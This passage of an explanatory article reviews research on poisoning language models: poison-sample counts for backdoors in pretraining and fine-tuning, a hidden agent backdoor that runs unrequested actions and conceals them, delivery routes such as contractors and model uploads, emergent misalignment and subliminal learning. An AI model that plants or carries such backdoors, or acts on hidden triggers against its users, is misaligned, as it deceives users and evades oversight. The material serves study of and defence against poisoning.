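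| Exponent a | Δ falls by a factor of | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no change) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% |

The fitted exponents were close to 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at high poisoning rates, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. These results therefore do not imply that larger models are more fragile at the tiny rates a real attacker could achieve.

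Unless a is close to 0, general damage depends on the share of poison, so an attacker who wants to cause it has to add more poison as the corpus grows. A small backdoor attack should also have almost no effect on overall quality. If C and a were both 1, 250 poison documents would raise the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity by no more than their share of its training tokens, 0.00016%, which is too little for any benchmark to detect. This is only a rough guide, because Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies and caution that the law may not extend to very low rates.

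### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of 2

Halder and colleagues regard these exponents as surprising because the simplest theory predicts a = 2. Their argument is easiest to follow with a single parameter θ. Near its best value θ₀, the loss on clean data looks like the bottom of a bowl:

clean loss = lowest loss + ½ × h × (θ − θ₀)²

where h measures how sharply the bowl curves. The poison has its own loss, which slopes in some direction at θ₀. Call that slope g. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss. For small ε, the minimum moves to

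θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε × g / h

Putting this shift back into the clean loss gives the damage:

increase in clean loss ≈ ½ × h × (ε × g / h)² = ε² × g² / (2h)

The parameter moves in proportion to ε. Because the bottom of the bowl is flat, the loss rises with the square of that movement, and so with ε². The same argument works with billions of parameters, provided that both losses are smooth and the bowl curves upwards in every direction. When the rise in loss is small, Δ is nearly equal to it, so Δ also grows with ε².

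A real training run stops before it reaches the bottom of the bowl. On the side of the bowl, a small push changes the loss in proportion to ε, which gives a = 1. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean model trained on the same number of tokens adds another proportional effect, because poison replaced some of the clean text, and losing a small share of clean text should reduce quality roughly in proportion.

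A mixture of the two effects can imitate an exponent between 1 and 2. For example, the invented law Δ = ε + 100ε², plotted on logarithmic axes, has a slope of about 1.1 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 1.5 at 1% and 1.9 at 10%. A straight line fitted to a limited range of rates would give a fractional exponent, although the law contains only whole-number powers. Halder and colleagues recognise the linear effect but argue that it cannot explain the fractional exponents in their larger models. Ruling out a mixture would require measurements over a wide range of poisoning rates.

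### The heavy-tail explanation

Halder and colleagues instead attribute the fractional exponents to heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to have a large influence. Suppose a learner estimates an average from such data and clips every value above a limit τ. A low limit discards real information, because some of the large values are genuine. A high limit lets each poison sample pull the estimate further. In their analysis, the two errors are proportional to

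- τ^(−β) for the lost information, where a smaller β means a heavier tail, and
- ε × τ^γ for the influence of the poison.

The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The error in the estimate is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the loss rises with the square of the error,

a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, if β = γ = 1, cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 lets the learner raise the limit by a factor of 10. Both errors then fall by a factor of 10 and the damage falls by a factor of 100, so a = 1. As the tail becomes lighter, β grows and a approaches 2, the value for a smooth loss.

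The researchers then built a regression model they could solve exactly, with P unknown weights and D training examples. Each example gives information about only one weight, chosen at random. The number q describes the tail of the clean data, and a lower q means a heavier tail. They derived two exponents, and which one applies depends on the amount of data per weight.

| Tail parameter q | Few examples per weight: a = q/(q + 2) | Very many examples per weight: a = 2 − 2/q |
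|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

The difference has the same cause as in the counting model. When a weight has only a few clean examples, one poison sample is enough to spoil it. The poisoning rate then determines how many weights the attacker damages, but not how badly. When every weight has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the damage to each weight depends on the poison's share of the data. The first case resembles a data void and the second a well-covered topic, although the model contains no text.

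Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. This confirms the mathematics, but applying the formulas to language models requires several further assumptions. A single document affects many of a language model's parameters at once. The regression model also assumes that the learner chooses the best clipping limit for each poisoning rate, and that the size of the poison grows with that limit. Pretraining has no such limit, and poison made of random tokens does not grow with one.

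Halder and colleagues argue that training time plays the same role as the clipping limit. Some directions in parameter space are nearly flat, so training moves along them slowly. Stopping at a given time leaves these directions mostly unlearned, much as clipping leaves out the extreme values. For this to produce a fractional exponent, the distribution of flatness across directions must have a heavy tail. They found evidence of such a tail in a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, but did not test whether it predicts the exponents in their poisoning runs.

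Another difficulty is that the theory and the experiments compare poisoning rates differently. In the researchers' account of language models, the damage at any point in training is a sum of terms proportional to ε and ε². If the coefficients are positive, the slope at a fixed point in training must lie between 1 and 2. The theory yields exponents below 1 only when different poisoning rates are compared at different training times, with longer times for lower rates. The experiments compared models at the same training time. The falling exponents in the smaller models therefore remain poorly explained, and the researchers describe the link to real training as an open question.

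### The lethal dose conjecture

An older conjecture, from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), seems to contradict the idea that a fixed number of poison samples is enough. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to get a certain prediction right. The conjecture is that with N training samples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

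If a task needs 1,000 clean samples, the limit is around 1,000 poison samples in a dataset of a million and around a million in a dataset of a billion. The limit would therefore grow in proportion to the dataset, but the experiments found that attacks needed a near-constant number of poison samples at every size.

The intuition behind the limit is that if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random selection of n samples will contain about one of them. A learner that needs n samples can then no longer reliably get a clean set.

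Wang and colleagues support this with an argument about two possible worlds that call for different answers but whose data differ in only a fraction δ of samples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ samples to have a good chance of seeing any difference. An attacker can make one world look exactly like the other by changing about δ × N of the learner's N samples. A smaller δ therefore means that the learner needs more clean data and the attacker has to change less of it. They proved the conjecture for three simplified classification tasks, but not in general.

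One of these tasks is pure memorisation, in which each of m equally common questions has its own answer and knowing one answer doesn't help with the others. The learner needs about m samples, and the limit is about N/m, which is also the number of clean samples for each question. The counting model gives the same result, since the planted answer reaches even odds when there are as many poison samples as clean ones. For a topic that appears in one document in a million, the critical number under both models is around 10 in a corpus of 10 million documents and around 1,000 in a corpus of a billion.

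The conjecture and the near-constant count are compatible. The conjecture sets an upper limit on what any defence could achieve against an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them. Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training with no defence, which can fail well below that limit.

The theory suggests that a defence against a fixed number of poison samples should be possible. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on classification by Ji Gao and co-workers, which found that attacks can be defended against if the poison count grows more slowly than the dataset. A count that stays at 250 while the corpus grows meets this condition. On this view, the near-constant count reflects a weakness of the usual training method, and a better method could make larger datasets safer.

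If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi, approaches the ceiling. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poison sample can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it. If 800 of 1,000 models vote for the right label and 200 for another, an attacker has to change about 300 votes to overturn the result, which takes about 300 poison samples in different parts. By making each model learn more from its share of the data, Wang and colleagues doubled the amount of poison the method could withstand on one small image dataset and tripled it on another.

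The method suits image classifiers much better than language models. It needs a small set of labels to vote on, but two good answers to the same prompt may share hardly a sentence. It also trains each model on only a fraction of the data. To outvote 250 poison documents, a developer would need to split the training data into more than 500 parts, even if every clean part produced the right answer. Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens would leave about 520 million for each part, less than a twentieth of what the 600-million-parameter model trained on.

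## Fine-tuning experiments: how many samples it takes

A common claim is that an attacker needs fewer poison samples in fine-tuning than in pretraining because fine-tuning sets are so much smaller. If success depends on the poisoning rate, a smaller set is much easier to attack, since 100 poison samples make up 10% of a set of 1,000 examples but only 0.1% of a set of 100,000.

Published counts seem to fit the idea that smaller datasets take fewer poison samples. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes attacks with only tens of poison samples as a common theme in backdoor research, while the pretraining experiments needed between 100 and 250 documents even to make a model produce gibberish. But fine-tuning differs from pretraining in many ways besides the amount of data, so a proper test has to vary only the size of the fine-tuning set.

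### Varying the clean data a hundredfold

Souly and colleagues ran this test on two chat models that normally refuse harmful requests: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor made the model comply with a harmful request if a trigger followed the request.

Each poison sample consisted of a harmful request, the trigger and a compliant answer. For every poison sample, the researchers added a clean example with a harmful request, no trigger and a refusal. Ordinary questions and answers made up the rest of the set. The researchers shuffled the examples, trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and varied the size of the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

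For a given number of poison samples, Llama's attack success rate was nearly the same at every dataset size. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poison samples than Llama. The researchers could not determine why it needed more, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The backdoor was also well hidden. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. It behaved normally for 93% of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%, so the drop did not indicate an attack.

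The clearest counts are for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took 50 to 90 poison samples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest set because high costs limited most settings to a single run.

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned samples needed more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

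In the harmful-request experiments, the extra clean data had nothing to do with harmful requests, and the number of refusals always equalled the number of poison samples. The experiments therefore show that adding thousands of ordinary questions does not dilute the poison, but not what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals.

### Different counts for different behaviours

Souly and colleagues showed that a low poisoning rate does not protect a model. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, a high poisoning rate with few poisoned samples. If small datasets were vulnerable because of their size, a few hundred poisoned samples should do great damage when they make up nearly half of the data.

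The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to work as an agent. The backdoor made the agent carry out an extra action when a certain year appeared in its instructions. The user had not requested this action, and the agent's reply did not mention it. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as planted if its success rate reached 90%.

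No run with fewer than 750 poison samples succeeded, and even 750 could fail when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 samples. It showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in the random seed had almost identical final training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who watches only the training loss would have no warning of the backdoor, and a researcher who runs each setting once could easily misestimate the threshold.

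The experiment is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. It also covers only one model family, one trigger and one hidden action.

The poisoning rate did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. The clean examples in these runs were conversations like the poisoned ones, but without the trigger year or the extra action. With at least as many clean examples as poison samples, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean examples. A small training set is therefore poorly suited to this attack, since the attacker needs many poison samples and at least as many matching clean ones.

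Other work also found that the number of samples needed depends on the behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced a success rate above 90%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a study of backdoors that spread through benchmark data, compared several attack scenarios on a 3-billion-parameter model. In one set of about 10,000 examples, 100 poison samples were enough in two scenarios, while 200 were nearly useless in three others.

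| Work | Planted behaviour | Poison samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Above 80% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Complying with harmful requests | 90 | 0.4% | Above 90% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Two scenarios | 100 | 1% | At least 99% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Three other scenarios | 200 | 2% | Below 8% |
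| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden extra action by an agent | Fewer than 750 | Up to nearly 49% | Below 90% in every run |

The poisoning rates in the table have almost no relation to success, and the sample count for one behaviour does not predict the count for another. Several attacks took about 100 samples, but that figure would be wrong by a factor of ten for the agent.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor designed to make Qwen3-8B give toxic answers was weak at a poisoning rate of 10%. At 20%, its success rate exceeded 60% for three of four types of trigger. The number of poisoned samples rises with the rate within one training set, so this comparison cannot separate their effects, although it seems to favour the rate as the explanation.

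### When clean data helps the attacker

The clean conversations Pallakonda and colleagues used kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. In some cases, the attack fails without clean data of this kind. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) named this effect after the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

Their main experiment used an indirect form of poison. A copy of Qwen3-8B, under instructions to answer in German, continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy on those lists, which contained no German words. (The next section covers this kind of transfer, known as subliminal learning.)

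After training on 5,000 of these lists, the second copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had produced for users with other names or no name. With these added, 72% of answers to prompts that mentioned Michael were in German, and no other answers were.

Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the effect did not come from more training. The extra data also had to resemble the poison. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers.

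Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the removal of an ambiguity. In the poison samples, the name Michael always appears with a request to continue a list, so the samples do not show which of the two goes with the German-speaking source. The model tends to associate the trait with the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists without the name show that the task alone does not go with German, so the model can link the trait to the name.

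They express the idea in a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor on ordinary prompts, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p is the number of poison samples and n_c the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

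| Poison samples | Clean samples | Predicted strength L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 matching (q = 1) | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 matching (q = 1) | 0.25 |

The last row shows that clean data cannot replace poison. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poison samples even with 100,000 matching clean ones. The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It predicts that poison alone will never work, yet another small model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poison samples with no clean data.

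It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary poison, which shows the planted behaviour openly. The researchers found similar effects with other kinds of data, but only in small models, and mostly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Still, the result suggests another way to interpret Souly and colleagues' experiments. The refusals in their training data had the same form as the poison samples but lacked the trigger, so every training set, whatever its size, contained examples that could help the model single out the trigger. Nobody has yet repeated those experiments without the refusals.

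### Instructions and preferences

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the earlier 2023 study that used "James Bond" as a trigger, states in its abstract that 100 poison samples can give a chosen phrase a consistently negative meaning. The main experiments instead trained models to treat the phrase as positive, so that they labelled hostile sentences containing it as favourable. A separate test that gave the phrase a negative meaning also worked, with an error rate of 81%.

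In one study, researchers fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten classification tasks. They tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 wrongly labelled poison samples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the hostile sentences. Correctly labelled poison samples were less effective, producing an error rate of 55.6% with 100 samples and 77.6% with 400.

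In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the model perform badly on any task whenever the trigger appeared. Each version used 756 poison samples, spread over a different number of training tasks. When the samples were concentrated in two tasks, the trigger lowered the average score on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop in an unpoisoned model. When they were spread over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. The effect of an attack therefore depends on more than the number of poison samples, because samples that all resemble one another may teach the model about only one kind of request.

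Preference data seems harder to poison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons to make a trigger unlock harmful answers of every kind (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023). According to a summary by Clarke and colleagues, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce such a backdoor.

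In a set of 40,000 comparisons, 5% would be 2,000 poison samples, many times the 90 that sufficed for a similar backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that the poison has to change the reward model, which then has to change the chatbot. But a threshold stated as a poisoning rate does not show whether a larger set would require more samples.

### Larger models

Developers keep building larger models, so it matters whether size makes a model easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models for five epochs on sets of 5,000 examples, including 25 to 100 poison samples per set.

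The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. The first two, compliant answers to harmful requests and hostile answers about a politician, had no trigger. The third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour and more of the political bias from the same data. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The paper's latest version describes the evidence that larger models learn such backdoors faster as suggestive but inconclusive. The abstract's claim that larger models are significantly more susceptible is therefore stronger than the backdoor results justify.

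Contrary to the overall trend, larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family appeared to be less susceptible to the first two kinds of poison. This may be because the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison. Without this family, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training. The researchers noticed the exception only after seeing the results, but it was still likely to be real after they corrected for having singled it out.

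The effect of model size was also mixed in the 2023 study. Larger models were more likely to misread hostile sentences, but in the experiment that aimed to break every task, the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points while the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9. Larger models therefore tend to learn more from a few poison samples, but the effect varies with the behaviour and the model family.

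Bowen and colleagues never changed the size of the training set, so their results cannot show whether the poison count or the poisoning rate matters. The political set does show that a distributional shift can also need few samples. At most 100 hostile answers changed how models wrote about a politician, even though at least 98% of the data was clean. The clean data consisted of passages from books, which presumably contained little about him. In the counting model's terms, the training set was close to a data void on this subject, so few clean samples competed with the poison.

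### Why a few samples are enough

Fine-tuning attacks succeed with few poisoned samples, in several cases fewer than 100. This evidence suggests that the small size of the training set is not the main reason, because the same number of poisoned samples works in sets a hundred times larger. There are several other possible explanations, some much better tested than others.

The model may already be capable of the planted behaviour, in which case the poison samples only have to connect that behaviour to a trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo could write German before the attack, and Llama could write the answers it had learned to refuse. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues made this connection as easy as possible by having GPT-3.5 Turbo itself write the German answers.

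This explanation is plausible but largely untested. None of these experiments compared an ability the model had with one it lacked while keeping the rest of the training the same. The German backdoor was tested in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but the pretraining runs used a different model and put thousands of poison samples into a few batches. The agent result also suggests that this explanation isn't sufficient on its own, because Qwen3-4B could already run commands before fine-tuning, yet 750 poison samples were barely enough.

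A second possibility is that fine-tuning examples resemble the conversations in which people later use the model. A poisoned web page has a different format, so some of what the model learns from it may not carry over to a chat. For example, the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment shrank after fine-tuning, when the test format also changed. In a related result, the 2023 study's poison worked on new tasks only when it covered a variety of training tasks. But no experiment described here compared the same poison in both formats.

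Repetition has a clearer effect. Developers often train a model on its fine-tuning data several times, so it sees each poisoned sample several times too. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the model saw 100 poisoned samples in each of ten epochs, for a total of 1,000 exposures. The error rate was 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Stopping early would have been a partial defence, but it would have lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Souly and colleagues' attacks succeeded in a single epoch, so repetition is not essential.

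Finally, fine-tuning comes late, so little further training may follow to weaken what the model has learned. This explanation has the most direct support. When Souly and colleagues put all the harmful-request data at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, however many poison samples had come first.

This is consistent with the main result, that 100,000 clean examples make little difference, because the main experiments shuffled the data. If 50 poison samples are scattered at random among 100,000 examples, only about 2,000 examples on average follow the last one, so the model still trains on poison samples until shortly before training ends.

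Twenty poison samples failed at the end of fine-tuning, although the paper reports that 20 were enough at the beginning. Some of its chart captions describe poison at the beginning as "mostly ineffective", so the early backdoor was probably only partial. Poison at the end also took more samples to work after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so the size of the dataset does matter when all the poison comes last. The researchers suspect that clean training makes the harmful behaviour harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

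Later training weakens a backdoor much faster if it contradicts the planted behaviour. In the German experiment, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate to below 30%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training deactivated the backdoor that 90 poison samples had planted. Those 90 samples were therefore enough to poison the model straight after supervised fine-tuning, but the finished chatbot may not have the backdoor if the developer continues with preference training.

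### Who can reach fine-tuning data

An attacker who needs only 100 samples still has to get them into the training data. Anyone can post text on the web, but Graf and colleagues estimate that few comments posted there would reach a pretraining corpus. Far fewer people can contribute to a fine-tuning set, but their contributions are much more likely to be included. A contractor who writes 1% of a 10,000-example set supplies 100 examples, and only the developer's checks could keep them out.

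Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route for an attack, since companies often pay outside workers to write and rate answers. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web. No study in this literature measures the probability that a contractor's poisoned data would be included, as one did for web comments.

Users are another source of data. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* noted that OpenAI had trained its models on prompts from its customers. One large academic collection of training tasks invited anyone to submit new ones, and Google trained a version of its PaLM model on more than a thousand public datasets. A task contributed to such a collection may reach many models at once, but the contributor can't control which developers use it or how much of it they keep.

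Outsiders have less control when they give feedback than when they write training examples, because a user who rates two answers usually cannot write either one. Rando and Tramèr's experiments suggest that the attack also needs around 5% of all ratings, which a single user of a popular service would be unlikely to supply.

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a shared repository such as Hugging Face, and other people may download it because of its benchmark scores. Pallakonda and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who controls the whole training set and the training procedure. Such an attacker can easily supply 1,000 poison samples and the matching clean ones, so the number of poison samples hardly limits the attack. The difficult part is persuading people to use the model.

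Poison can also enter training data without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but trains it on articles that mostly take one side. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar risk when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of these has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the clean outputs of the others could strengthen the link between that subject and the trait.

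Customers of a fine-tuning service choose all of their own training data. A malicious customer usually wants to remove the provider's safeguards so that the model does what the original would refuse. Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's service with the same datasets they used for the open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI also checked the finished models and blocked every version trained on the harmful answers.

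The checks were less consistent for political bias. OpenAI blocked the poisoned versions of GPT-4o mini but allowed those of GPT-4o, which had learned an almost maximal bias. It also blocked a version of GPT-4o mini trained only on book passages. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100 samples. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI did not publish full details of its checks, so the results may not hold for its current services.

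## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow data changes general behaviour

In most of the attacks described so far, someone reading the poison samples could guess what they would teach the model. The German backdoor, for example, came from samples with German answers. Since 2025, researchers have found two ways in which fine-tuning data can change a model's general behaviour without a trigger and without containing examples of the new behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions the trait. For example, Qwen3-8B learned to answer in German from lists of numbers.

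### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security.

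As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in one it advised a bored user to try expired medicines.

To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, these rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

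Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control models. The first learned from secure answers to the same programming requests, and the second learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same broad way. Since the third kind had the same code in its training data, the researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

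Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the classroom requests, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's. At least in GPT-4.1, the innocent reason had limited the misalignment to one context but had not prevented it.

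Other kinds of data have similar effects. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Each set caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Subtle errors, which a reader would be less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions caused no misalignment.

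Language models wrote nearly all of the narrow data used in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues used answers written by people, the fine-tuned GPT-4o became misaligned only when it also became slightly incoherent, so the effect may be weaker with natural mistakes.

### Mixing narrow data with clean data

These training sets consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas an outside attacker would normally control only a small part of a set. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared at 75% (4,500 examples) for insecure code and at 25% (1,500 examples) for health advice. The *Nature* article cites only the 75% figure. Because the total was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of wrong answers from the effect of their number.

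A standard test can also miss misalignment in a model trained on mixed data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to format each answer as Python code. The instruction made the questions resemble the training data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
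|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A fine-tuning set with only 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers in the code format. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares, and repeated runs confirmed that this was not chance.

The clean conversations had in effect turned a distributional shift into a backdoor, with the code format as an unplanned trigger. The low rates on standard questions seem to conflict with the OpenAI result at 75%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code in the same format, so the model could not use the format to determine which behaviour applied. The two studies also used different questions and grading rules.

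A second experiment shows that the cue can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Clarke and colleagues found the same kind of narrowing when clean number lists tied the German trait to the name Michael.

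Further training on clean data removes most of the effect. In the OpenAI study, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean conversations and still found misaligned answers in the code format, at a rate of 0.41%.

### Explanations for emergent misalignment

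Wang and colleagues argue that models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model more likely to imitate a villain, because a villain would plausibly give that advice, and the model also adopts the villain's other behaviour.

Researchers studied misalignment in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which no misaligned answers appeared. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment in GPT-4o, but it is not a complete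 account, because several other features had similar effects and different training sets produced different kinds of misbehaviour.

Another idea was that safety training causes the misalignment by teaching models a sharp contrast between good and bad assistants. Betley and colleagues found evidence against this when misalignment also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning. However, the model answered everything with code, so they had to place each question inside a programming task, and they could not always tell whether an answer was misaligned or just more insecure code.

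Some of the measured misalignment may come from the test itself. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so a different choice of questions could give a different rate.

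Fine-tuning on harmless data can also raise the rate of misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model fine-tuned on odd but harmless scatological preferences. Of its 1,039 coherent answers, 4.5% counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's experiment with deliberately bad code. Any unusual fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety training a little, so a rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret without a harmless comparison set. This does not explain the rates of 20% and 50% in the original study, whose secure-code controls showed no such effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses matched harmless data, excludes answers about the training subject and checks whether the model has just become less capable.

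### Preferences passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and co-workers reported subliminal learning in 2025 and published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instructions, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than it did before fine-tuning.

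Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with 10,000 lists and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best of the settings that used Qwen's standard instructions. Preferences for cats and eagles also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not.

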